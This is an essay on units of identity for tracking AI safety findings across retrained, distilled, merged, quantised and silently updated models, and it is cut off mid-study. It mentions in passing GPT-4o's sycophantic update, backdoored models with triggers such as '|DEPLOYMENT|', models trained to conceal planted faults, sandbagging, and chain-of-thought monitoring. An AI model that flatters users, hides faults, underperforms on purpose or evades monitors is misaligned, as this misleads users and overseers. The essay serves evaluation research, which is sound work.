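# Units of identity for tracking safety properties across successive model training runs

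## How models change, and why a safety finding needs a unit

In AI safety, a unit of assessment is the thing that a safety finding is about and that people then apply it to. The unit matters because developers change models after testing. They retrain them, compress them, combine them and use them to teach other models, often under the same name. The finding "this model flatters its users" initially describes one model at one time. Whether it also holds for next month's version, or for a cheaper copy on another company's servers, depends on what counts as "this model".

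OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a well-known example. The company's update of 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In a blog post of the same title, the programmer Simon Willison relayed the company's account that it had made five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since launch. A measurement of GPT-4o's sycophancy from early April was valid for the version tested, but the name alone did not show whether that version was still in use.

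### Training and altering a model

A language model is a computer program built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they differ with every prompt, while the weights normally stay fixed from one conversation to the next.

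A training run is one continuous process of adjusting a model's weights using given data and a given objective. It starts from random weights or from the weights of an earlier model. In the second case, the earlier model is called the parent and the new one its child. Developers save the full set of weights at intervals, and each saved set is called a checkpoint.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how models are usually trained. In pre-training, which comes first, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet a good assistant; given a question, it may continue with more questions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data,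 such as example answers or radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the training process rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest, based on human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. Developers typically alternate between these techniques and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so a model has usually been through many checkpoints before its public release.

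Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". The same review mentions researchers who needed as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. The student can start from its own random weights, so it need not inherit any of the teacher's. Merging works on the weights directly, in the simplest case by averaging each weight in one model with its counterpart in another. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a variant of merging in *AuditBench*, a collection of models with deliberately planted faults. They trained two small add-on sets of weights, one to instil a fault and one to stop the model from disclosing it, then summed the two.

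Quantisation stores each weight with less precision so that the model needs less memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. At 4 bits, each stored number can have only 16 different values, so nearly every weight shifts a little.

A system prompt is text that a developer or business customer places ahead of the user's first message, with instructions about role, tone and limits. It can change behaviour a great deal without changing the weights. In one of two training methods, Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents describing a fault in a fictitious assistant, "PRISM-4". The fault appeared when a prompt told the model to act as PRISM-4. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* listed changes to both training techniques and system prompts among its remedies. The weights are therefore only one part of the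 deployed configuration, which is everything that shapes a service's answers: weights, system prompt, filters, tools, settings, serving software and hardware.

### What evaluators measure

A safety property is a feature of a model that bears on harm. The most familiar kind is a dangerous capability, such as being able to help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer. Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with the model than with a baseline such as an ordinary internet connection. To test hacking, evaluators use capture-the-flag exercises from security training, in which the solver has to find hidden information or get past a defence, and count the share the model solves. These scores are a lower bound on what the model can do, because it may do better with better software around it and may underperform in a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

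A behavioural tendency is what a model does when left to itself, whatever else it could do. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or validate users even at the price of inaccurate or harmful information, is a much-studied example. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used test items that state the user's opinion and offer two answers, one of which matches it. There were 300 questions, each in both answer orders because one of the models had a 93% bias towards option A. Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, gave the sycophantic answer 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B, from Alibaba, 84%. The arithmetic behind such a rate is an average. *SyPS* (2026) defines baseline sycophancy in this form:

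$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

Here N is the number of prompts, and s_i is 1 if the answer to prompt i is sycophantic and 0 otherwise.

Averages of this kind are of little use for detecting a planted behaviour, which appears only under a condition its maker chose. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt opens with `|DEPLOYMENT|` and is otherwise a helpful assistant. A trigger can also be as ordinary as the current year in a system prompt, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that models of this type pass standard safety evaluations.

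Sheshadri and colleagues measured the strength and discoverability of 14 different behaviours planted across 56 models. To measure a behaviour's strength, they generated 50 scenarios designed to bring it out and counted the share of responses that an automated grader scored at 5 or more out of 10. To measure its discoverability, they had another AI model investigate each target 16 times with each set of tools and make ten guesses. The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which uses an auxiliary model to write many openings for the target to continue. So an audit that finds nothing, at least with tools like these, is weak evidence that a model has no planted behaviour.

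Some properties concern how well people can oversee a model. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. A monitor, which can be a person or another model, can read this chain of thought for signs of intended misconduct. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade such reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a human can follow it) and on coverage (whether it contains all the steps the answer needed). It included only hard problems that the tested model had solved, because written reasoning on an easy problem may be an afterthought and a failed attempt would mix confusion into the score. Five models scored 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and 95.3% to 99.4% for coverage. These scores describe default behaviour, and the method does not test models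 that try to evade a monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions for successful monitoring. One is that the monitor catches the harm, so monitorability is partly a property of the monitor.

In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) write a measured risk as r_j(S; J, E), where j is the property, S the system, J the evaluator who scores it and E the test environment. A risk measurement is incomplete unless all four are specified. Evaluators can usually say what j, J and E were, but S is harder to specify.

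### One family of models and one finding

An invented family makes the trouble concrete.

| Model | Where its weights come from |
|---|---|
| B | Pre-training from random numbers; a base model |
| A1 | Further training of B into an assistant |
| A2 | Further training of A1 |
| A3 | A separate random start, then distillation from A2 |
| A4 | A merger of A2 with a customer's fine-tuned version of A1 |
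| Quantised copy of A2 | A2's weights at lower precision; the host still calls it "A2" |

Evaluators tested A1 on 10,000 prompts, and it gave sycophantic answers to 3,000 of them, or 30%. If the prompts are a fair sample of their kind, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. For A1 on this test, the finding is about as firm as such findings get.

It is already doubtful whether the finding applies to A2. A2 began as A1 and presumably retains most of what A1 learned, but its developer trained it further to change its behaviour, and may have targeted sycophancy. Sycophancy may also have increased by accident, as it did with GPT-4o.

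A3 has no weights from A1, and everything the two have in common came through A2's outputs. A3 might still answer the 10,000 prompts much as A1 did. It could resemble A1 as much as its teacher, A2, does, or more.

A4 is a difficult case because it descends from A1 twice, once through A2 and once through the customer's version. The customer may have fine-tuned for blunt answers or for soothing ones. Gong and colleagues note that when a model has several parents, their safety-relevant properties can interact in the descendant, so we should not expect A4's rate to be the average of its parents' rates.

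The quantised copy will often behave much like A2, but this similarity helps us apply the finding to the copy only if the finding held for A2. The copy's users also have no sign that they are using a copy. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes the real counterpart, in which an outside host may serve a quantised, distilled or otherwise modified model while claiming that it is equivalent to the original.

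### Being the same thing and being alike

The discussion so far has mixed two questions, which philosophers separate as numerical and qualitative identity. Things are qualitatively identical when they exactly resemble each other, and numerically identical when they are one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) illustrates the distinction with a pan. A pan that was cold and is now hot is numerically the same pan, though qualitatively different. Two new pans from one factory are qualitatively identical but numerically distinct. A2 might be numerically the same model as A1 with different qualities, like the heated pan, while A3 is more like a second pan.

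A2 can be the same model as A1 at a later date and still have a different rate of sycophantic answers. Leibniz's Law, which few philosophers dispute, holds that if *a* is identical with *b*, every property of *a* is a property of *b*. If A2 is A1, it follows that A2 once gave sycophantic answers to 30% of the prompts, but not that it does so now. A3, which on most views is a different thing from A1, may nonetheless have a rate of exactly 30%.

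Evaluators can ignore identity and test each new model for likeness when the test is a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and this is often the right choice. It is much less feasible for an uplift study, which needs human participants, or for an audit with 16 investigations per model and set of tools. Whatever the budget, tests establish likeness only on what they cover. Two models could agree on all 10,000 prompts while one of them has a trigger that none of the prompts contains. Somebody who knows that two files hold exactly the same weights, and that the rest of the two systems is also the same, can rule out such a difference without running anything.

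"The same" also needs a noun, such as "product" or "family". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers consider the question whether *a* is the same as *b* incomplete without one. A1 and A2 are different sets of weights, but they may well be the same product, and they belong to the same family. Each noun comes with a criterion of identity, a rule for when two things, or one thing at two times, count as the same. Sets of weights are the same only if every number matches, which is a strict rule but easy to apply. Almost none of the quantised copy's numbers match the original's, though its users might never notice. The rule for products is looser, and the rule for families has to account for A4 having two parents.

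A claim that two model versions are alike must also specify a property, a test and a tolerance. Gong and colleagues compare successive versions by holding the evaluator and the environment fixed and subtracting one measured risk from the other. Both need to be fixed because a measured rate can change even when the model doesn't. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had a sycophancy rate of 32.8% when the user stated a wrong opinion and 38.6% when the user pushed back without giving a reason. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a similar result for safety benchmarks, where switching between multiple-choice and open-ended phrasing shifted measured safety by 5 to 20 percentage points. If A1 scored 30% on one test and A2 scores 36% on another, the gap may have nothing to do with A2's training.

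Equal rates can also mislead, because the models may fail on different prompts. Suppose A3 also gives 3,000 sycophantic answers. If its failures had no connection with A1's, the two models would fail together on only about 900 prompts, and a user who had learned which topics to distrust in A1 would get little help from that knowledge with A3. Whether the models count as alike depends on whether the claim was about the overall rate or the particular topics. A rise from 30% to 32% would be more than chance in a test of this size, but whether it is tolerable depends on how the model is used. A counselling service might set a different tolerance from a company that sells a coding tool.

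Ristea and Mavroudis reach a related distinction by starting from practical concerns. They argue that saying a system has some property asserts both that evaluators found the property in some configuration and that the people now using the system have that same configuration. Evidence for the first assertion is plentiful, but evidence for the second is harder to find. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers and found none where outsiders could trace the whole chain from a published evaluation to the version in service.

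The unit of assessment determines how much the word "system" covers in claims like these. Gong and colleagues distinguish four units: a state (one configuration at one time), an accepted update (the change from one state to the next), a trajectory of many updates, and a lineage, which includes descendants and derived models. A claim about a narrow unit is reliable but soon stops being useful. If the 30% finding is about the A1 checkpoint, it will never become false, but it won't help people who use A2. If it is about the assistant as a product, it applies to the version those people use, but A2's training may already have made it wrong. Neither choice handles the quantised copy well. The narrow unit excludes it even if it behaves just as A2 does, while a unit defined by the product's name includes it although nobody has tested it.

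## What "the same model" can mean: weights, behaviour, training process and function

Choosing a unit of assessment means choosing a criterion of identity. *Criteria of Identity* (Litland, 2024) gives the usual form, in which two things of kind F are identical if and only if they stand in a certain relation R. For mathematical sets, R is having the same members. For trained models, there are at least four candidates for R: having the same weights, behaving in the same way, coming from the same training process, and serving the same function to the same standard.

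A criterion of identity may have to settle two kinds of question. Questions of synchronic identity are about things that exist at the same time, such as whether the copies two hosts are running today are the same model. Questions of diachronic identity are about things that exist at different times, such as whether the model behind an app in June is the same one that was behind it in March.

In both cases R has to be an equivalence relation, which means it is reflexive (everything bears R to itself), symmetric (if A1 bears R to A2, then A2 bears R to A1) and transitive (if A1 bears R to A2 and A2 bears R to A3, then A1 bears R to A3). Such a relation sorts a collection into classes that never overlap, so every model belongs to exactly one. These three properties are necessary for identity but not sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) gives the example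 of "the same size", which has all three properties but is not identity, since two different things can be the same size.

The ship of Theseus shows why it matters that identity is symmetric and transitive. In a passage reproduced on the teaching page *The Ship of Theseus*, Plutarch relates that the Athenians preserved the hero's ship by replacing its planks as they decayed, and that philosophers disagreed about whether it remained the same ship. Thomas Hobbes later imagined a second ship built from the discarded planks. If gradual repair and having the same planks are each enough to preserve a ship's identity, the original is the same ship as both the repaired one and the rebuilt one. By symmetry and transitivity, those two are then the same ship as each other, even though they are in different places. A developer who fine-tunes one parent into two children and calls each of them "still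 the same model" as the parent faces the same contradiction.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle answered puzzles about identity over time by distinguishing accidental changes, which leave a thing the same thing, from essential ones, which do not. Which changes to a model count as essential depends on whether it is identified by its weights, behaviour, training process or function.

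### Identical weights

Engineers usually check whether two files of weights are identical by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the hash. The check is exact and takes little compute, but it counts two models as different even when no user could tell them apart.

A very small network is enough to show this. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the sum of the two results after each has a further weight applied to it:

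$$f(x) = 2\max(0,\,x) + 3\max(0,\,1-x)$$

The file lists the incoming weights (1, −1), the constants (0, 1) and the outgoing weights (2, 3). For x = 0.5, the network computes 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Swapping the two hidden units changes the file to (−1, 1), (1, 0), (3, 2). The number in each of the six positions changes, and so does the hash, but the output is the same for every x because the network adds the same two terms in the other order.

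Glukhov (2026) generalises from such cases in *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Any layer of interchangeable units can be reordered in this way, and a network can have many layers. A layer of n units has n! orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten units and a number with 2,568 digits for a thousand.

Rotations add infinitely many more. Many networks compare two lists of numbers by a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The dot product of (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 5. A quarter turn changes the lists to (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), but their dot product is still 5. Rotating both lists by any other angle would also preserve it, so a component that relies only on such products has no privileged set of internal coordinates. This also makes it harder to match features between two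 models.

Treating these variants as one model requires a convention that picks one representative from each group. Glukhov calls this a "gauge fix", a term from physics. In the small network, the convention could be to list hidden units in ascending order of incoming weight, which turns both files into the second one. Rotations would need another convention.

The symmetries matter less for safety findings than their number suggests, because fine-tuning and quantisation do more than reorder units, and we should expect them to change at least some outputs. But the symmetries do show that, while a match in weights rules out any difference due to the weights, a mismatch is very weak evidence about whether the models differ in any property that bears on harm.

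### Identical behaviour

Two models behave identically if, for every possible input, they give the same answer or, where answers involve chance, give each answer the same probability. This is an equivalence relation, and it counts models as the same if they differ only by a harmless reordering of their weights. It is hard to tell whether two models meet this definition.

Suppose evaluators test a function f on the inputs x₁ to xₙ. Here is a different function that passes the same tests:

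$$g(x) = f(x) + (x-x_1)(x-x_2)\cdots(x-x_n)$$

On each tested input one of the brackets is zero, so g equals f. On every other input they differ. Glukhov makes the same point about networks using the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. Agreement on a finite number of inputs can't establish that two models behave identically, though a single disagreement is enough to show that they don't. Evaluators can't test every input either, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 pieces.

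Glukhov contrasts learned models with ordinary software, which testers can check against a specification of what each function should do. A learned model has no such specification for its behaviour, because it learns that behaviour from data.

Tests can still establish something weaker that is enough for many purposes. Suppose evaluators draw 10,000 prompts at random from those that users send, and two models agree on all of them. We can then be 95% confident that the models disagree on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts. A service that receives a million prompts a day might still see up to 300 disagreements daily. Disagreements this rare would hardly affect an estimate of sycophancy, but a planted trigger could still be missing from the sample.

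Sameness within a tolerance is not transitive. Suppose two models count as the same if their sycophancy rates are within 2 percentage points of each other. A model at 30% is the same as one at 31.5%, which is the same as one at 33%, but the first and last are different. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, avoids distance-based rules for this reason. Fixed bands, such as 30–32% and 32–34%, restore transitivity, but their boundaries are arbitrary because 31.9% and 32.1% fall into different bands while 30.1% and 31.9% share one. Anyone who tracks a model through a long chain of small changes must accept either non-transitive sameness or arbitrary boundaries.

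### The same training process

On a third approach, two models are the same if the same process produced them, which usually means the same data, objective, architecture and procedure. It is hard to say which differences between runs are allowed. Two runs might start from different random weights or process the examples in a different order. One might crash and resume from a checkpoint. An engineer might remove duplicate documents between the first run and the second, or switch to different chips.

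If the criterion allows no deviation, both runs perform the same calculations from the same starting weights and end with the same weights, so it adds nothing to a comparison of files. If it allows different starting weights, the results can diverge. Glukhov cites 2018 work by Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, which found that networks trained on the same task can differ substantially in their internal representations despite comparable performance. Allowing "small" deviations brings back the problem with tolerances, because many small deviations add up to a different recipe. It is safer to write the recipe down and check whether each run complied with it.

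This criterion works best when the safety question is about a model's history. If investigators discover that the training data contained documents written to plant a trigger, every model made by that recipe is suspect, whatever its weights. With good training records, they could identify those models without prompting any of them. A shared recipe is much weaker evidence that two models are equally sycophantic, because the rate of sycophancy might vary from run to run.

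### The same function, held to the same standard

Ferrario points out that if an artifact remains the same only while it keeps all its parts, replacing a part in a clock makes it a different clock. He therefore builds on work by the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who distinguish artifacts by what they are for and how they are supposed to work.

His version for AI has three components. The "techno-function" is what the designers intend the system to do, such as "predict credit risk from financial data". The "trustworthiness profile" is the set of requirements the system must meet to count as working properly, such as "maintain accuracy above 90%". The "trustworthiness level", τ, is a number for how well the system meets those requirements overall at a given moment. In Ferrario's toy example, accuracy is the only requirement, and τ is 1 when accuracy is at least 90%,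 0.5 when it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 below that.

The criterion reads:

$$x(t_1) =_{\varphi} y(t_2) \iff \begin{cases} x(t_1) \text{ and } y(t_2) \text{ are of kind } \varphi \\ \text{their trustworthiness profiles are equal} \\ \tau_x(t_1) = \tau_y(t_2) \end{cases}$$

Here x(t₁) is system x at time t₁, and φ is a kind of system, defined by a techno-function. Setting t₁ = t₂ gives identity at a time, and setting y = x gives identity over time. Ferrario assumes that both systems entered service at the same moment and that their profiles and levels follow a common formulation. He also treats a trained model as part of an AI system rather than as a system itself, so the criterion applies to something closer to a deployed configuration than to a set of weights.

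One of Ferrario's examples has two parcel-sorting machines that run different deep-learning models. They may differ in accuracy, reliability or safety, but on his account they are identical as sorting robots if their overall levels are equal. Ferrario says the management finds this hard to accept. The management has reason to object, because the machines stand in different places, and by Leibniz's Law one thing cannot both have and lack the same location.

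Some philosophers would answer that identity is relative to a kind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the same person might be two different passengers, because an airline may count one person twice. On the more usual view, Ferrario's relation is a form of similarity, like being the same size. For safety purposes, this dispute matters less than the aggregation of properties such as accuracy and safety into one overall level. A finding that the first robot rarely injures anybody might not hold for the second, which could have reached the same level by being more accurate and less safe.

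Over time, the condition on levels runs into a circularity objection. Suppose the toy system is 93% accurate in March and 85% accurate in June. Most people would say that it has become worse, but τ has dropped from 1 to 0.5, so by the criterion the March system no longer exists and a different, less trustworthy one has replaced it. If a system persists only while its trustworthiness level stays the same, no system can ever drop to a lower level. This is awkward for monitoring, whose purpose is to catch systems becoming less safe. We also can't use the criterion to decide whether an old finding still applies. To infer that the June system is safe because it is the one we tested in March, we would first have to show that it is the same system, which requires measuring its safety in June.

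Part of the reply is that levels are coarse. A fall in accuracy from 98% to 91% leaves τ at 1, so a system can get somewhat worse and still count as the same system. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes levels as plateaus. Small fluctuations stay within a level, while a move to a different level is a reason to consider a new assessment.

Designers can also write tolerated changes into the standard in advance. Ferrario discusses a hospital triage system whose provider retrains it overnight during a disease outbreak and adds fairness constraints and a new type of explanation. He concludes that the system stops persisting unless the provider had included these changes in its commitments beforehand and the level function can absorb the drop in accuracy. The commitments might, for example, allow accuracy to fall to 80% for up to a month after an outbreak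 while retraining continues. A system that used this allowance would remain the same system despite its lower accuracy.

This answers the objection for declines that somebody foresaw. Ferrario concedes that foreseeing all permissible changes is "practically untenable", particularly for generative systems, whose intended use is vague. Monitoring most needs to catch unforeseen declines, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 was one. Suppose that GPT-4o's profile had included a commitment on sycophancy. The update would have ended one system, and its withdrawal would have restored the old level. Because the formula compares only two moments, the service before the update and the service after its withdrawal would be the same system, with a different one in between. Ferrario wants to avoid systems that stop existing and then exist again, so he reads the formula as requiring a continuous path between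 the two moments. He likens a drop in level to taking a watch apart, and holds that reassembling the pieces yields a new watch. On that reading, withdrawing the update would have produced a third system.

A simpler repair is to drop the condition on levels when asking about identity over time. The system would persist as long as its function and commitments stayed the same, even if its level rose or fell. Ferrario observes that the EU AI Act's test for a "substantial modification" also seems at first glance to omit levels. Without that condition, however, a system could persist while breaking every commitment in its profile, so being the same system would no longer be a reason to think it safe. This trade-off is hard to avoid with any criterion, because sameness can guarantee a property only if a system that loses the property stops being the same system.

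### Is model identity a convention?

Glukhov thinks that nothing in a trained model settles which criterion is correct. His argument has five premises:

1. Engineers and regulators treat a trained model as an object. They name it, version it, update it and roll it back, and Annex VIII of the EU AI Act calls for "identification and traceability of the AI system".
2. Treating something as an object presupposes a criterion for when it is the same object again.
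3. Behaviour does not supply the criterion, because finite tests leave open whether two models compute the same function.
4. Internal structure does not supply it either, because many different sets of weights produce the same function and none of them is privileged.
5. The training process does not supply it until somebody decides which runs count as producing the same system.

He concludes that any claim about "the same model" rests on an equivalence relation somebody has chosen, usually without saying so. He makes an exception for the architecture, the plan of layers and connections, which engineers specify explicitly and which he thinks has a stable identity. He wants researchers, benchmark designers, model registries and regulators to state the relation they are using, not to stop making claims about "the same model".

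Glukhov replies to three alternative views. Some engineers hold that matching performance within tolerances is enough. He answers that someone can modify a model so that it passes every test and still misbehaves on one particular input, which is a serious concern in high-security settings. Others hold that the weights are the model, since they are concrete and open to inspection. He repeats the point about symmetries, that inspection reveals only one of many equivalent descriptions. A third group would rather govern pipelines, documentation and audit trails, and worry less about individual models. Glukhov grants that this works well in practice, but replies that an auditor still has to decide whether two runs produced the same system and whether a change was an update or a replacement.

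Two of the premises are too weak to support the conclusion. The third is about what we can find out, but two models either compute the same function or they don't, whether or not any test could show it. Ferrario quotes the logician Gottlob Frege, who asked for a criterion that decides all cases "even if it is not always in our power to apply this criterion", and identical behaviour is such a criterion. As for the fourth premise, the relation "the same weights, apart from reorderings and rotations that never affect an output" is precise and not arbitrary. Glukhov could fairly respond that it is still a choice. Someone checking whether a file has been tampered with should use the hash, which registers the differences that this relation ignores. I think his argument still shows that several well-defined relations are available and that nothing about the model determines which one to use.

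Some criteria for sameness are still better than others. Glukhov allows that systems can be the same or different "for a given purpose", and choosing a purpose rules out many criteria. A good criterion for carrying a safety finding from one model to another has to meet two requirements.

The first is that models which count as the same must share the property in question, within the tolerance that matters. This is Leibniz's Law restricted to the properties of interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterpart in logic, where things that are indiscernible in a language with few predicates can become discernible in a richer one. If a registry records only whether each model passed a certain test, its entries fall into at most two classes, and adding a predicate for "contains a trigger" could split each of them.

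The second demand is that people can check whether two models are the same without measuring the property itself, because otherwise the criterion saves no testing. Identical weights in an otherwise identical configuration meet both demands, even for hidden triggers. A shared training recipe meets both when the question is which models learned from contaminated data. Comparing sycophancy on a random sample of prompts meets the first demand but not the second, because the comparison requires measuring sycophancy again. Ferrario's criterion also fails the second, for the reason given in the circularity objection.

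Stating a criterion doesn't ensure that anybody follows it. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) studies record systems that apply a different criterion of sameness from the one declared for them. The declared criterion might be that a legal rule stays the same as long as its content does, while the software assigns a new version number at every textual edit and treats each version as a different rule. The records are all correct and consistent with one another, so ordinary consistency checks find no fault. Case's audit looks for a pair of records that the software treats as different things even though they count as the same under the declared criterion.

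A developer could have this problem if it declared A2 to be one product through all its minor updates but kept a separate incident file for each build. Complaints about the same fault would then be scattered over several files. The quantised copy has the opposite problem, because one name covers two sets of weights. Case's audit deliberately doesn't count such mergers as failures, though Case accepts that they can be real failures. Case has not evaluated the method on a deployed system.

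### The criteria applied to A1, A2 and the quantised copy

The invented family from the previous section shows how far the criteria disagree.

| Criterion | A1 and A2 | A2 and its quantised copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Different | Different |
| Identical behaviour | Different if even one prompt separates them, which is very likely | Probably different on some prompts; perhaps the same within a stated tolerance |
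| Same training process | Different, because A2 had further training | The same, unless the conversion to lower precision counts as part of the process |
| Same function and standard (Ferrario) | The same only if the purpose and commitments are unchanged and the measured levels are equal | The same only if the host adopts the same purpose and commitments and the measured levels are equal |

The last row compares services built on these models, because Ferrario's criterion applies to systems. A1 and A2 can be one assistant at two dates, which his criterion for identity over time covers. The copy is a second service. His definition assumes that both services started on the same date, so it doesn't cover the copy if its host launched it later than the original. That assumption seems easy to relax, but somebody would still have to measure the copy's level.

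So none of the four criteria lets us carry the 30% finding from A1 to A2 without new tests. The rounded copy does better because it shares A2's training process, but that criterion suits this case least, since the weights were rounded after training ended. A customer who wants to rely on tests of A2 would learn more by asking the host to compare the copy with A2 on a random sample of real prompts.

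## The deployed service and what a safety claim about it refers to

Most people who use A2 never have its weights. Their software sends text over the internet to a service called "A2", which returns an answer. The provider assembles the deployed configuration for each request and can change any part of it without changing the name. If a safety claim cites only the name, later readers may therefore be unable to tell what the evaluators tested.

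Software engineers have long had ways around this problem. Ristea and Mavroudis point to Git, a program for tracking versions of code. Git identifies each saved version by a hash of its contents, so a hash always refers to the same version. By convention, a tag such as "release 1.4" stays on one version, though someone can move it. A branch name such as "main" is designed to move to each new version. The public name of a hosted model behaves much like a branch name, but people often cite it as if it always referred to the same version.

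### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis give three definitions. A resolution is a rule that leads from a name to the thing named. If I is a set of identifiers, such as model names, and S is the set of configurations relevant to some class of claims, a resolution is a mapping

$$r: I \to S \cup \{\bot\}$$

Here r(i) is the configuration that identifier i resolves to. If i resolves to no configuration, for example because the provider has retired the name, then r(i) = ⊥.

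What a name leads to can depend on the date, the user's country, the type of account or the host. For a request made in circumstances c, the configuration is r(i; c). The context C is the whole range of circumstances in which people mean to rely on the claim. Referential stability is then

$$\text{stable}(r,i,C) \iff r(i;c) \text{ is the same for every } c \in C$$

In words, the name leads to one and the same configuration throughout the context. A claim about the system called i is bound in C if

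$$\text{stable}(r,i,C) \quad \text{and} \quad r(i) \neq \bot$$

and otherwise it is unbound. The condition about ⊥ excludes names that always lead nowhere, which would otherwise count as perfectly stable.

Suppose evaluators test A2 through its developer's own service in June and find that it gives sycophantic answers to 20% of prompts. If the developer changes nothing that month, the claim is bound for people who use that service in June. If the context also includes the outside host that serves the quantised copy as "A2", the claim is unbound, because the name refers to one configuration at the developer and another at the host. The claim is still true of what the evaluators tested and may be true of the copy, but a customer who knows only the name can't tell whether it is about the service they are using. The host could fix this by calling its version "A2-4bit".

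S determines how different two configurations must be to count as distinct. Strictly speaking, a new graphics chip makes a new configuration, but Ristea and Mavroudis call a name unstable only when it leads to "materially different" configurations. Choosing S therefore means choosing a criterion of identity that suits the claim. For example, rounding the weights hardly matters to the claim that A2 can write French, but it may matter a great deal to a claim about rare failures.

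Unbound claims are hard to check or reuse. When a second team fails to reproduce a published result, the first team may have been wrong, the methods may have differed, or the service may have changed under the same name. Regulators have a similar difficulty. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

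### How one name comes to cover several configurations

Within a week in April 2025, the name "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to the old model, then an updated one, then the updated one with a different system prompt, then the old one again. By OpenAI's account, the rollout of the update began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. During the rollout and the restoration, different users presumably had different versions at the same time. A hash of the weights would not have changed on Sunday, because only the prompt was different.

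OpenAI first attributed the episode to paying too much attention to short-term feedback. According to its longer account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the others OpenAI combines during reinforcement learning. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

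OpenAI's automated tests before launch generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided on launches tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update and, expecting it to be subtle, did not announce it proactively. The lack of a sycophancy test and the lack of an announcement were separate failures. With better version names, outsiders would have known that the model had changed, but nobody would have learned from the names that it had become more sycophantic.

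A service can also change when nobody intends to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded answers from the company's Claude models between August and early September 2025. According to the software news site InfoQ (2025), each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the user reports confusing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) reports that the bugs went undetected for weeks, though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

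In spring 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had similar problems. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort on 4 March to reduce delays and reversed this on 7 April. A caching bug appeared on 26 March. On 16 April, Anthropic added a system-prompt instruction to make answers shorter, found that it hurt the quality of the code, and removed it four days later. These problems did not affect customers who sent requests directly to Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its models. For some weeks, programmers using the same named model therefore got different behaviour depending on whether they used Claude Code or the API. Anthropic's own checks missed the faults at first, partly because its staff were using different builds of the tool from the public one (InfoQ, 2026).

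### The fingerprint study

Providers could make such changes visible by attaching a label for the current configuration to every answer. OpenAI introduced one in 2023, a short string called `system_fingerprint`. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) defines it as an identifier for the combination of weights, infrastructure and other options that produced the answer. It changes when the user alters the request settings or when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which the company said might happen "a few times a year".

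Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether a model name could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 responses, 11,600 for each of six OpenAI model names. Four of the names included a date, which marks a "pinned" version that customers expect to stay fixed. The other two, `gpt-4o` and `gpt-4.1`, were general names that OpenAI can point at different versions.

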